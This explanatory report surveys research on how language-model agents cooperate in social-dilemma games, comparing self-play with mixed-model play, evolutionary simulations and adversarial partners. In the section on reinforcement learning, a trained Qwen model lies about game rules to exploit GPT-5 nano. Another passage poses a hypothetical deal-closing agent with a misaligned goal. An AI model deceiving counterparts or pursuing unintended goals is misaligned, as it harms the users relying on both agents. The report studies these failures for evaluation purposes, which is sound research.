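The first four models' averages differ by less than 3 units in self-play, but range from 7.8 to 29.9 with partners who never contribute. Qwen gave the least of the four in self-play and by far the most to partners who never contribute. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini were almost identical in self-play, but GPT-5.6 Luna took much more advantage of generous partners. Tests with partners who always give 2 reveal hardly any of these differences, because such partners behave much as copies of these four models would.

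A player who doesn't know that its partners follow a script may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to find out what they do, so it would be too strict to count every unit in these games as a mistake. Contributions made after the outcome is settled are better evidence of a mistake, since they are pointless whatever the player believes about its partners. GPT-5.6 Luna never made one with partners who always gave 0 or always gave 4, and Gemini and Claude Haiku almost never did. Qwen wasted about 10 units per game in this way and Grok about 14. Some of this may have been bad arithmetic, because the prompt lists every past contribution but doesn't add them up. Claude Haiku usually stopped at the right moment, though, so at least one model could work out the total.

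The models did respond to their partners, even if they rarely gave the best response. In games with partners who always gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5% for those models. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would explain half. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also found that models could notice a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjust, although they adapted less well than people to changes in the environment. A model can thus be sensitive to its partners' behavior but insensitive to the stakes, and a test has to vary both to detect this.

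Grok opened with 4 units in about half of its games with scripted partners and with 2 in the rest, before it had seen any of them act. It then mostly repeated its opening move, which alone accounted for 74% of the variation in its total. A few games with one partner could therefore have made Grok look either very generous or close to fair, largely by chance.

### One different player in the group

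Huynh and colleagues also tested mixed groups of two models, covering every pair and every way of dividing the six seats. At the three risk levels used in these mixed games, Gemini's copies had reached the target in all 60 self-play games. When Qwen replaced one of the six Gemini copies, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games.

Gemini's copies usually give exactly 2 units each per round, which is just enough to meet the target. The pool then stands at 108 before the last round, and every player has to give 2 more. In that position, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. If Qwen had given its usual 2 units in the last round instead of nothing, and everyone else had acted the same, 298 of the 323 failed groups that included Qwen would have reached the target. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna were also fragile, succeeding 78% of the time on their own but in only 9 of 30 games with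 one Qwen player.

Gemini's better self-play payoff does not show whether it or Claude Haiku would be the better choice for a mixed group. Haiku was clearly more robust in groups with one Qwen player, where it succeeded in all 30 games. On average, Haiku contributes slightly more than its fair share. The extra units are wasted in self-play, but they provide a safety margin when a partner is unreliable. Grok's much larger excess contributions also protected a group. One Grok player was enough to bring five Qwen players to the target in 25 of 30 games, although Qwen players had never reached it without help at these levels of risk.

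Most models gave less when their partners were generous. With five Grok players in the group, Claude Haiku gave 16.1 units on average, Gemini 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 10.5. Haiku and Gemini mainly stopped giving once the pool was full, which is sensible, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from early on. Self-play would not have revealed this willingness to let others contribute, because copies of these three models are less generous than Grok.

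These games all used the original prompt, with its climate account and no stated goal. A selfish goal changed how several models played against their own copies, so the failures in mixed groups might also differ with another prompt. Each model occupied a fixed block of seats within each condition, so position could have had some influence.

### Which model spreads

If people replace low-earning agents with higher-earning ones, the population of agents will change over time. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs from their games. At each step, one agent compares its average payoff with another agent's and may switch to the other's model. The probability of switching is

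1/(1 + e^(−difference))

where the difference is the other agent's payoff minus its own. An agent that sees another earning one unit more therefore switches with a probability of about 73%. New models enter rarely, so each newcomer either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives.

The result depended on the size of the population. Players within a single group share a pool and a lottery, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff unless disaster is certain. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, players reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

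With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini took over almost completely at both 50% and 90% risk. The payoffs at 90% risk explain the change. In a group of six Gemini players, each earns 20 units. If Qwen replaces one of them, it earns about 9.5 and the other five earn about 9.2 each. Qwen lowers everyone's payoff, including its own, but still earns slightly more than the only agents it is compared with. In a population with one Qwen and 29 Gemini agents, most Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and still earn 20. The 29 Gemini agents average about 18.1, almost twice what Qwen earns, so Qwen is much less attractive to copy.

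The switch to Gemini happened in populations of just seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, Qwen won in both the small and the larger population. In CoopEval's simulation, successful models spread and cooperation increased. But the simulation compared each model's average payoff across a whole population, so it could not have detected the advantage of harming one's own group.

Self-play payoffs alone could not have predicted these outcomes. At 90% risk, Qwen's copies earned an average of 2.2 units, the lowest of the five models, yet Qwen did best in the population of six. The winner also depended on which other models were available. GPT-5.6 Luna won the small population at every tested level of risk when Qwen was excluded, and won the larger one at 50% and 90% risk when Gemini was excluded. Each mixed-group payoff in the simulation comes from only ten games, and Huynh and colleagues limit their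 conclusions to these five models in this one game. Adding a sixth model could change the winner again, even if the other five stayed the same.

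## What happens when different models play each other

In the collective-risk game, groups that mixed two models often failed where groups of copies had succeeded. Pairs of different models fail in similar ways in prisoner's dilemma experiments, and it helps explain these failures that many models cooperate only as long as their partner does.

### One defector in a pair

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos tested four open models from 2024 in every pairing: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each pair played ten 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In the main version, the models named an action without reasoning first.

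The three larger models cooperated in every round, with their own copies and with each other. Llama-3-8B almost always defected against its copy. When any of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, both players defected in almost every round.

The researchers report each result as a distance from the game's equilibrium. If the two players cooperate in fractions *a* and *b* of the rounds, the distance is √(2*a*² + 2*b*²), which is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. The pairs that included Llama-3-8B averaged between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. The larger models were therefore not cooperating unconditionally, although they seemed to be in self-play. Tit-for-tat and GRIM would do much the same against a player that almost always defects.

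Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the collapse contagious and write about mixed populations, but they tested only pairs, where refusing to cooperate with a defector is sensible. Testing whether one defector would also turn two larger models against each other would require groups of three or more.

The collapse may also depend on the prompt. The larger models' cooperation with their copies broke down when the actions had neutral names, and Llama-3-8B's defection also varied with the wording. It cooperated with its copy in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but in 51% when the prompt presented the same payoffs and action names as an unnamed task. The researchers ran the mixed pairs only with the named game, so Llama-3-8B, which set off the collapse, might well have cooperated under a slightly different prompt. When the larger models reasoned step by step before choosing,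 they mostly defected even against their own copies.

### Sixteen models in every pairing

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers newer models and many more games. Affonso had 16 mostly inexpensive models play themselves, each other and scripted partners in 38 games, with five runs of each match-up. Nine stronger models played only the scripted partners, with one run each.

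Ten of the games tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Across those ten, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where their success rates ran from 62% to 85%.

Most of the 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves about as much as with other models, or more. Affonso concludes that self-play gives an upper bound on how much most models cooperate with others. He plots the comparison without giving figures, so it isn't clear how much cooperation typically drops when a model plays a different one.

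A short calculation suggests where this upper bound comes from and when it would fail. Suppose a model cooperates with probability *c* after its partner has cooperated and with probability *d* after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds, the model cooperates in a fraction

*d* + (*c* − *d*)*q*

For Claude Haiku 4.5, *c* was 68.5% and *d* was 5.1%. By this formula, it would cooperate about 5% of the time with a constant defector, 37% with a partner that cooperates half the time, and 69% with a constant cooperator. A model like this would cooperate more with its copies than with less cooperative models, and less with its copies than with more cooperative ones. Affonso's 16 models included several that hardly ever cooperated, so the upper bound may depend on which models he chose.

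The choice of partners also affects the range from 1.5% to 71.5%, because the models at its two ends faced different partners. In Affonso's counts, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31% for GPT-5 Nano. Many partners reward cooperation, so a cooperative model is partly responsible for how its partners treat it. But Opus played only scripts, while the other two also played other models.

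More than half of the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's stronger models and its cheaper Haiku models could come from the partners they faced. The stronger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more, which Affonso takes as a sign that the company's training makes more capable models more cooperative. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 49% of the time with partners that cooperated half the time, as Haiku's did, compared with 37% for Haiku. The same adjustment makes almost no difference to GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

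### Rewarding cooperation and defecting at the end

The next table covers five of the models that Affonso tested only with scripted partners. Affonso told them in the prompts that the game would last ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in round 9 | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
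| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

All five models rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but they differed sharply in the last round, when no partner can retaliate. Both Gemini models and GPT-4.1 almost always defected there, while Claude Opus 4.6 played as before. Given the first two columns, its 57% in that round probably reflects cooperating with nearly every script that had just cooperated and hardly any that had just defected, rather than choosing at random. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for such models, though he acknowledges that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

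Self-play would hide the advantage of defecting in the last round. At the payoffs in the first section, two players who cooperate for all ten rounds earn 20 points each, while two who cooperate for nine rounds and then defect earn 19 each. But if a player of one kind meets a player of the other, the one that defects at the end earns 21 and the other earns 18. Affonso didn't pair the stronger models with each other, so this is only a prediction based on how they played against scripted opponents.

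He also calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate straight after a defection, but tit-for-tat doesn't either. Tit-for-tat differs from GRIM in how it treats a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation, and averages based only on the partner's last move mix those rounds with all the others.

### Old and new versions

The 16 cheaper models all faced the same set of partners, so their cooperation rates are easier to compare. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the two trends give no reason to expect a new version to behave like its predecessor.

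Users don't all upgrade on the same day, so an old version of a model can interact with its successor. Self-play tests would show that GPT-4o Mini often cooperates and GPT-5 Mini rarely does, but only a game between the two would show how long GPT-4o Mini keeps cooperating with GPT-5 Mini.

### Why studies disagree about whether models cooperate

In CoopEval, recent models almost always defected in social dilemmas played only once. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found almost constant cooperation in ten-round games. They paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in all 15 possible ways, including each model with its own copy. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, the only change was that GPT-5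 defected in the last round of each of its games.

Repetition explains part of the contrast, and the stated goal explains more of it. Pal and colleagues told the models that their final reward was their total number of points, but not that they should maximise it. In a separate test, they asked the models what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of a round. Adding an instruction to maximise their own points made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro choose defection almost every time. CoopEval gave its models a similar instruction in every game, including the repeated ones, where they still cooperated fairly often. So the instruction can stop models from cooperating when they otherwise would, but it doesn't always do so.

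The names of the actions mattered for the older models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, but Pal and colleagues called the actions "L" and "R" and still got full cooperation. Friendly names are evidently not the only thing that makes models cooperate. Because the effect of names differs between models, an experimenter who finds cooperation with the usual names still has to check whether the models cooperate under different ones.

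The disagreement over Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain. It cooperated in every round with every partner in Pal and colleagues' study. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. Both studies used neutral letters for the actions. Affonso pooled ten different games and used a setting that makes a model's answers more random, which may account for some of the difference. Another possible cause appears in an example in his supplement, where the letter for "cooperate" changes from one round to the next while the prompt lists earlier choices by letter. A model that mixed up the letters could appear to cooperate more after defection than after cooperation.

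Games between two different cooperative models can leave the same gap in the evidence as self-play. In Pal and colleagues' open-ended games, all 15 pairings cooperated in every round, so none of them showed how a model would react to a defection. The researchers also asked the models directly, and their answers differed. In the version without a stated goal, GPT-4o said it would defect after any round in which either player had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would return to cooperation after both had defected, but not after it alone had cooperated. Llama 3.3 70B chose to cooperate in 13 of 50 answers even after it alone had cooperated. But a model's answers don't always match its play, as the collective-risk game showed.

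### When users copy whoever earns most

A partner can also differ because it has different instructions. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write cooperative and aggressive strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative strategies cooperated in almost every round with each other, but in only 37% of rounds against aggressive strategies written by the same model. If two users give the same model different instructions, the result could therefore be very different from a game between two copies with the same prompt.

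*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to large groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games. Groups of up to 256 players were practical because the programs could play without further calls to a model.

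Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many of the group had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers first filled each group with strategies from a single model. They call this self-play, although the players were different programs rather than identical copies.

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when all their strategies were selfish. With Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to about 40%, and GPT's all-selfish groups came close to the lowest possible total. The ranking changed in a game where players harvest a shared stock that can run out. Gemini did well there in groups of four, but its groups of 64 scored only halfway between the worst and best possible results, even when every strategy was collective.

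The researchers then simulated 512 users who could switch to another user's model and attitude. Users played in randomly formed groups that could mix all three models. Each user then compared results with one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. Occasional random changes kept every option available. The table shows averages near the end of 2,000 such steps. Welfare is 0% for the worst total the game allows and 100% for the best.

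| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Evolution left the collective-risk groups with 23% welfare, no better than if they had never cooperated. In this version, half the group must contribute in each round for everyone to benefit. The worst possible total, which counts as 0%, occurs when the group falls one contributor short, because almost half the players have then contributed for nothing. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes has a welfare of about 24%.

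Group size matters for at least two reasons. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The mix of players also varies more between small groups. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only collective users, who do well together and attract imitators. A random group of 64 would almost never contain only collective users.

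The models that spread did not have the best self-play results. GPT's selfish strategies earned almost the least possible when playing each other in the public goods game, yet they ended up with 65% of the users in groups of 64, and with 80% in the collective-risk game. Within a group, the players who contribute least earn most, but when others copy them, everyone benefits less.

CoopEval's simulation also let successful models spread, and it ended in nearly full cooperation. Its players had contracts, mediators or a lasting relationship with the same partners, while the players in Willis and colleagues' study were anonymous and couldn't communicate. This suggests that the rules of the game matter at least as much as the models. Willis and colleagues tested only three small models, limited their reasoning to save money, and kept each program fixed during a game. Stronger models that could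 revise their strategies might do better.

### Tests built around unfamiliar partners

Most of the experiments so far used whatever partners were available. Testers can instead choose the partners deliberately and keep them hidden from the agent's developers. Melting Pot, a benchmark that Joel Leibo and others introduced in 2021, did this for agents that learn by trial and error. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains that Melting Pot separates the rules of a game from the other players, called the background population. Testers can then change the other players while keeping the rules the same, and find out whether an agent has learned to cooperate or only to get along with its training partners.

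Smith and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for Concordia, a text-based simulation in which players write what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. There were five kinds of situation:

- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends choose which pub to visit
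- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Each agent played two roles. As a *visitor*, it joined a group of mostly background players and had to fit in with their habits. As a *resident*, its copies filled most of the places and background players took the rest. The resident role is close to self-play, but it also tests whether cooperation among copies survives a few outsiders. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did.

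The teams could practise on public scenarios before the organisers scored their agents on 14 new ones with players the teams had never seen. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the agents averaged 0.43, and only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. The agents had most trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned them too closely to familiar situations.

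For the final, the organisers had the five best agents and the baseline play each other. The agent that had led the first stage finished last, and the one that had come fourth won. The two had been practically level in the first stage, when the leader's Elo rating was only 24 points higher, which by the usual formula means about a 53% chance of beating the other. In the final, the winner finished 128 points ahead of the former leader, which means about a 68% chance. Three other ranking methods also ranked the winner first, but they placed the former leader fourth of six. The final is therefore moderate evidence that new partners can change which agent looks best.

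Every agent in the contest ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which managed an agent's memory and prompts. This kept richer teams from winning by paying for a better model, but it also meant that partners differed only in their instructions and code. Gemma 2 9B was a small model that sometimes failed to write anything relevant, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

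### What cross-play costs and when self-play is enough

With *n* models, there are *n* ways to pair a model with its copy and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 different pairs in all, or *n*² if the two seats differ. The number of combinations grows much faster with *n* in games with more than two players.

| Models | Copies only | All pairs | All pairs, seats differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 36 |
| 16 | 16 | 136 | 256 |
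| 25 | 25 | 325 | 625 |

Six models can fill a group of six players in 462 different combinations, even if the order of the seats doesn't matter.

Running both orders can prevent a mistake. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had their models play battle of the sexes, 11 of the 12 mixed pairings settled mostly on the first player's favourite event, whichever model was in that seat. With only one order, an experimenter might have concluded that the first model was the tougher bargainer. (The prompt also listed that event first, so it isn't clear whether the seat or the list made the difference.)

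Cross-play in short games still costs little. Affonso's whole study of more than 50,000 games cost less than $2,000. He left the stronger models out of cross-play because they cost 10 to 30 times as much per game as the cheaper ones, but even the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $0.15 per game against a script. Even if both players cost that much, five runs of all 45 pairs of the nine stronger models would have cost about $70 for a single game such as the prisoner's dilemma, or about $2,600 for all 38 games. Long negotiations and studies that repeat every match-up under many prompts cost more. In those cases, an experimenter could run every model with its copy and add a few pairs of models that differ as much as possible, such as a reliable cooperator and a frequent defector.

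Self-play has advantages besides its price. If two copies fail to reach a deal, the developer knows which model is responsible, whereas with two different models it could be either. A developer can also run the test without access to a competitor's model. The score stays comparable over time, while an average over many partners can change whenever one of them is updated or withdrawn.

Self-play is also the right test when an agent will meet its copies. A company might run a team of agents on one model, or two customers of a popular assistant might each have it bargain for them. How often this happens is an open question. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that deployments mix models, but they give no figures. If agents met at random, the chance that two of them run the same model would be the sum of the squared market shares. With three models at 50%, 30% and 20%, that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04,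 or 38%. With six models with equal shares, it is about 17%. So unless one model dominates the market, most random meetings would be between different models.

Agents that work for the same company probably meet their own copies far more often than they would if meetings were random. But those agents usually share their employer's goals, so they have less to bargain over than the players in a mixed-motive game. Agents that represent different people have more reason to bargain. They may run the same model, but their users will often have given them different instructions, as in the two studies of model-written strategies. A self-play test could come closer to this case by giving each copy its own user with different wishes.

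## Partners with conflicting or misaligned goals

Researchers call a group of agents "heterogeneous" if its members differ in almost any way, so the term does not distinguish between three kinds of difference. A partner can have different habits or abilities. It can have a different but legitimate goal because it serves another user, as when one agent buys and another sells. Or it can be misaligned, pursuing goals that its developer or user did not intend, or goals hostile to the other players. An agent with different habits may misread an offer, an agent serving another user may turn it down, and a misaligned agent may accept it and then do something neither user wanted.

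### Separating goals from ability

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied several of these differences one at a time. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, ran competing shops and repeatedly set prices. A shop that undercuts its rival earns more at first but risks a price war, so high prices last only if both sellers care enough about future profits. The researchers prompted patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and impatient ones over a short period. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level, the equilibrium price if the sellers meet only once.

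| Sellers | What differs | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | Nothing | 22% |
| Two impatient sellers | Nothing | About 0% |
| Patient 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models | Ability | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | Goal | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices | Information | 7% |
| Patient model and a simpler learning program | Method | 2% to 8% |

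Prices rose half as much when the sellers had different goals, but a difference in model size barely changed the rise. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, though they took much longer to settle. Sellers with unequal information or a different way of learning also failed to keep prices high. A mixed pair's failure to cooperate is therefore evidence of conflicting goals only if the experimenter has ruled out these other causes.

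### Flaws that copies share

In self-play, an experimenter can give two copies different users, but cannot pair a well-aligned model with a misaligned partner, because any flaw in the model is in both copies.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants an agent that gets its user a good price, but training produces one whose only goal is to close deals. Two copies negotiate the sale of a car worth $8,000 to the seller and $10,000 to the buyer. They agree immediately, and every test ends in a sale. The copies look like excellent cooperators because each sale gives the two users a combined gain of $2,000, the most possible, whatever price they agree on. If the buyer's agent then negotiates with a seller that tries to get a high price, the buyer may pay $9,999.

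The experimenter in this example meant to test a mixed-motive game, but the copies had no conflict because both had the same goal. Something similar could happen with any goal that concerns the state of the world rather than an agent's own score.

Self-play exposes some bad goals through low scores. Two copies that each want as many points as possible for themselves, for example, will often score badly in a social dilemma. But self-play scores don't reveal a bad goal that the copies share and can satisfy together, or a weakness that only a hostile partner would exploit.

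### How reinforcement learning made models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) produced partners that exploit such a weakness. They trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than usual. The training used self-play, with one set of parameters playing both sides.

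In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, every model's average score started above what constant defection would give, then gradually fell towards that level. The Qwen models followed the same pattern in two bargaining games, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

One of the bargaining games, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. It then reveals both hands and proposals, so players can respond to a lie or a greedy proposal in the next round.

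The best joint plan is to report hands honestly and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. If a player who defects always asks for all ten, the rules imply these average payoffs per round, provided that each player has the winning hand half the time:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Player defects | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

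This is a prisoner's dilemma with very little temptation to defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 2.5 points and raises the partner's by 25. Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to mutual defection. The trained agents reported their hands honestly, then both asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues next trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model that stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept growing. Qwen sometimes lied about the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beats rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. Under the payoffs above, a player who always believed such lies and gave up the coins would average 0 points, compared with 25 against an honest defector. The liar would average 55 points, only 2.5 more than it could get without lying.

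OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b accepted a similar lie and used its reasoning for arithmetic. Games between two honest copies of either model would not have revealed this weakness, because neither copy would have tested whether the other checks a claim. The evidence about closed commercial models comes from only one training run against GPT-5 nano, so we can infer little from it about today's much stronger models.

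### Rewarding a partner for good treatment

To prevent greedy play, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An action's *advantage* is how much better the player does from that point on than in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the player's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for an action = *A* + *βγ* × *B* × *S*

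Here *A* is the agent's own advantage from the action and *B* is its partner's. *S* is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. The number *β* sets the strength of the new term, and *γ*, which is slightly below 1, sets how quickly older rounds lose weight. Setting *β* to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

Piche and colleagues used *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the only earlier round had an advantage of +2 for the agent, *S* is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The credit for cooperating is then −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 1.8 = 0.62, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier round had an advantage of −2, the credit is −2.62 and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent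 and to stop when they have gone badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat. The next table shows the average score per round that an exact tit-for-tat player would get over ten rounds with this experiment's payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Own copy |
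|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Always defect | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The trained agents' results followed the pattern in the last row. They cooperated with their copies and with partners that always cooperated, and lost only slightly to partners that always defected. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with partners trained to maximise the joint score and almost always defected against partners trained to be greedy.

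Testing against a fixed set of partners can miss a weakness, so the researchers also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new opponent to maximize its own points against it. GPT-5 nano had lost more and more in the same kind of test. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, the opponent learned to cooperate because that was the only way to earn more.

The method was not fully reliable, as two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection. The agents had also played half their training games against earlier versions of themselves, but the variety this added was evidently not enough to explain the improvement, since three runs with these partners and *β* set to zero still ended in greed.

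### Training with varied partners

Google researchers Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of partners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed partners. A fixed partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks had to work out from the moves what sort of partner they had.

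The networks learned to cooperate with each other only when they trained against both fixed partners and another learner, without knowing which of them they were playing. When the researchers told the networks who their partner was, or trained them only against another learner, they learned mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. First, a network trained only against varied fixed partners learns to adapt during a game, finding the best response to whoever it meets, which makes it easy to manipulate. Second, when the researchers froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned *extortion*, a way of playing that makes cooperation the partner's best response while the extorter takes more than an equal share. One of the two learning methods produced a stronger extorter, which earned about 1.25 points per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.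 Third, when two extorters played, they pushed each other towards cooperation. This cooperation lasted except with the method that had produced the stronger extorter, where some pairs later fell back into defection.

So varied partners alone made the networks both adaptable and exploitable. The researchers did not train a new extorter against the networks from the full mix, so whether those networks would resist one is unknown. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to work with large language models, which already adapt to the contents of a prompt, but tested it only on small networks in this one game.

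### A partner who wants others to lose

Tit-for-tat protects a player by making cooperation pay, which works only if the partner wants points more than it wants to do harm. Suppose a partner values its own points minus *w* times the other player's points. At the payoffs of this report's running example, mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − 2*w* per round to this partner, mutual defection is worth 1 − *w*, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 3. If δ is again the chance of another round, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile for this partner when

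δ ≥ (1 + 2*w*)/(2 + *w*)

A purely selfish partner has a *w* of 0 and needs a δ of at least ½ to cooperate, as in the first section. With a *w* of ½, it needs a δ of at least 0.8. With a *w* of 1, it cares only about finishing ahead and needs a δ of 1, so it never cooperates in a game that might end. If both players have a *w* of 1, the game is pure conflict, or *zero-sum*.

Go, a zero-sum game, provides the best-known case of self-play training that failed against an unfamiliar opponent. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. One of these opponents won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. It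 won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured.

In theory, self-play training should be safest here, because an idealised version converges to the kind of unexploitable equilibrium strategy described in the first section. KataGo's training fell short of that ideal, and its excellent play against copies and strong humans didn't reveal that its strategy could still be exploited.

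Later defences closed it only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The result never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after further training.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. When the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, the attacker won only 4%.
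- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games.

Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training itself causes the problem. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore the positions that both evaluate incorrectly.

The Go results show that playing well against copies does not guarantee playing well against an opponent that looks for weaknesses, even in a game where theory favors the program. They are a reason to train opponents against agents in mixed-motive games too, but they don't show how often such agents would fail. The Go attackers could query a copy of their victim without limit, which an ordinary partner can't do. A selfish partner in a mixed-motive game may also do best by cooperating, as happened against the Advantage Alignment agent.

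Go also can't expose weaknesses that exist only in mixed-motive games. For example, a negotiator can threaten to walk away from a deal that both sides need. This kind of threat can't arise in a zero-sum game, where no outcome is bad for both players, so a Go program's record is no evidence of how an agent would respond to one.

### The greedy newcomer

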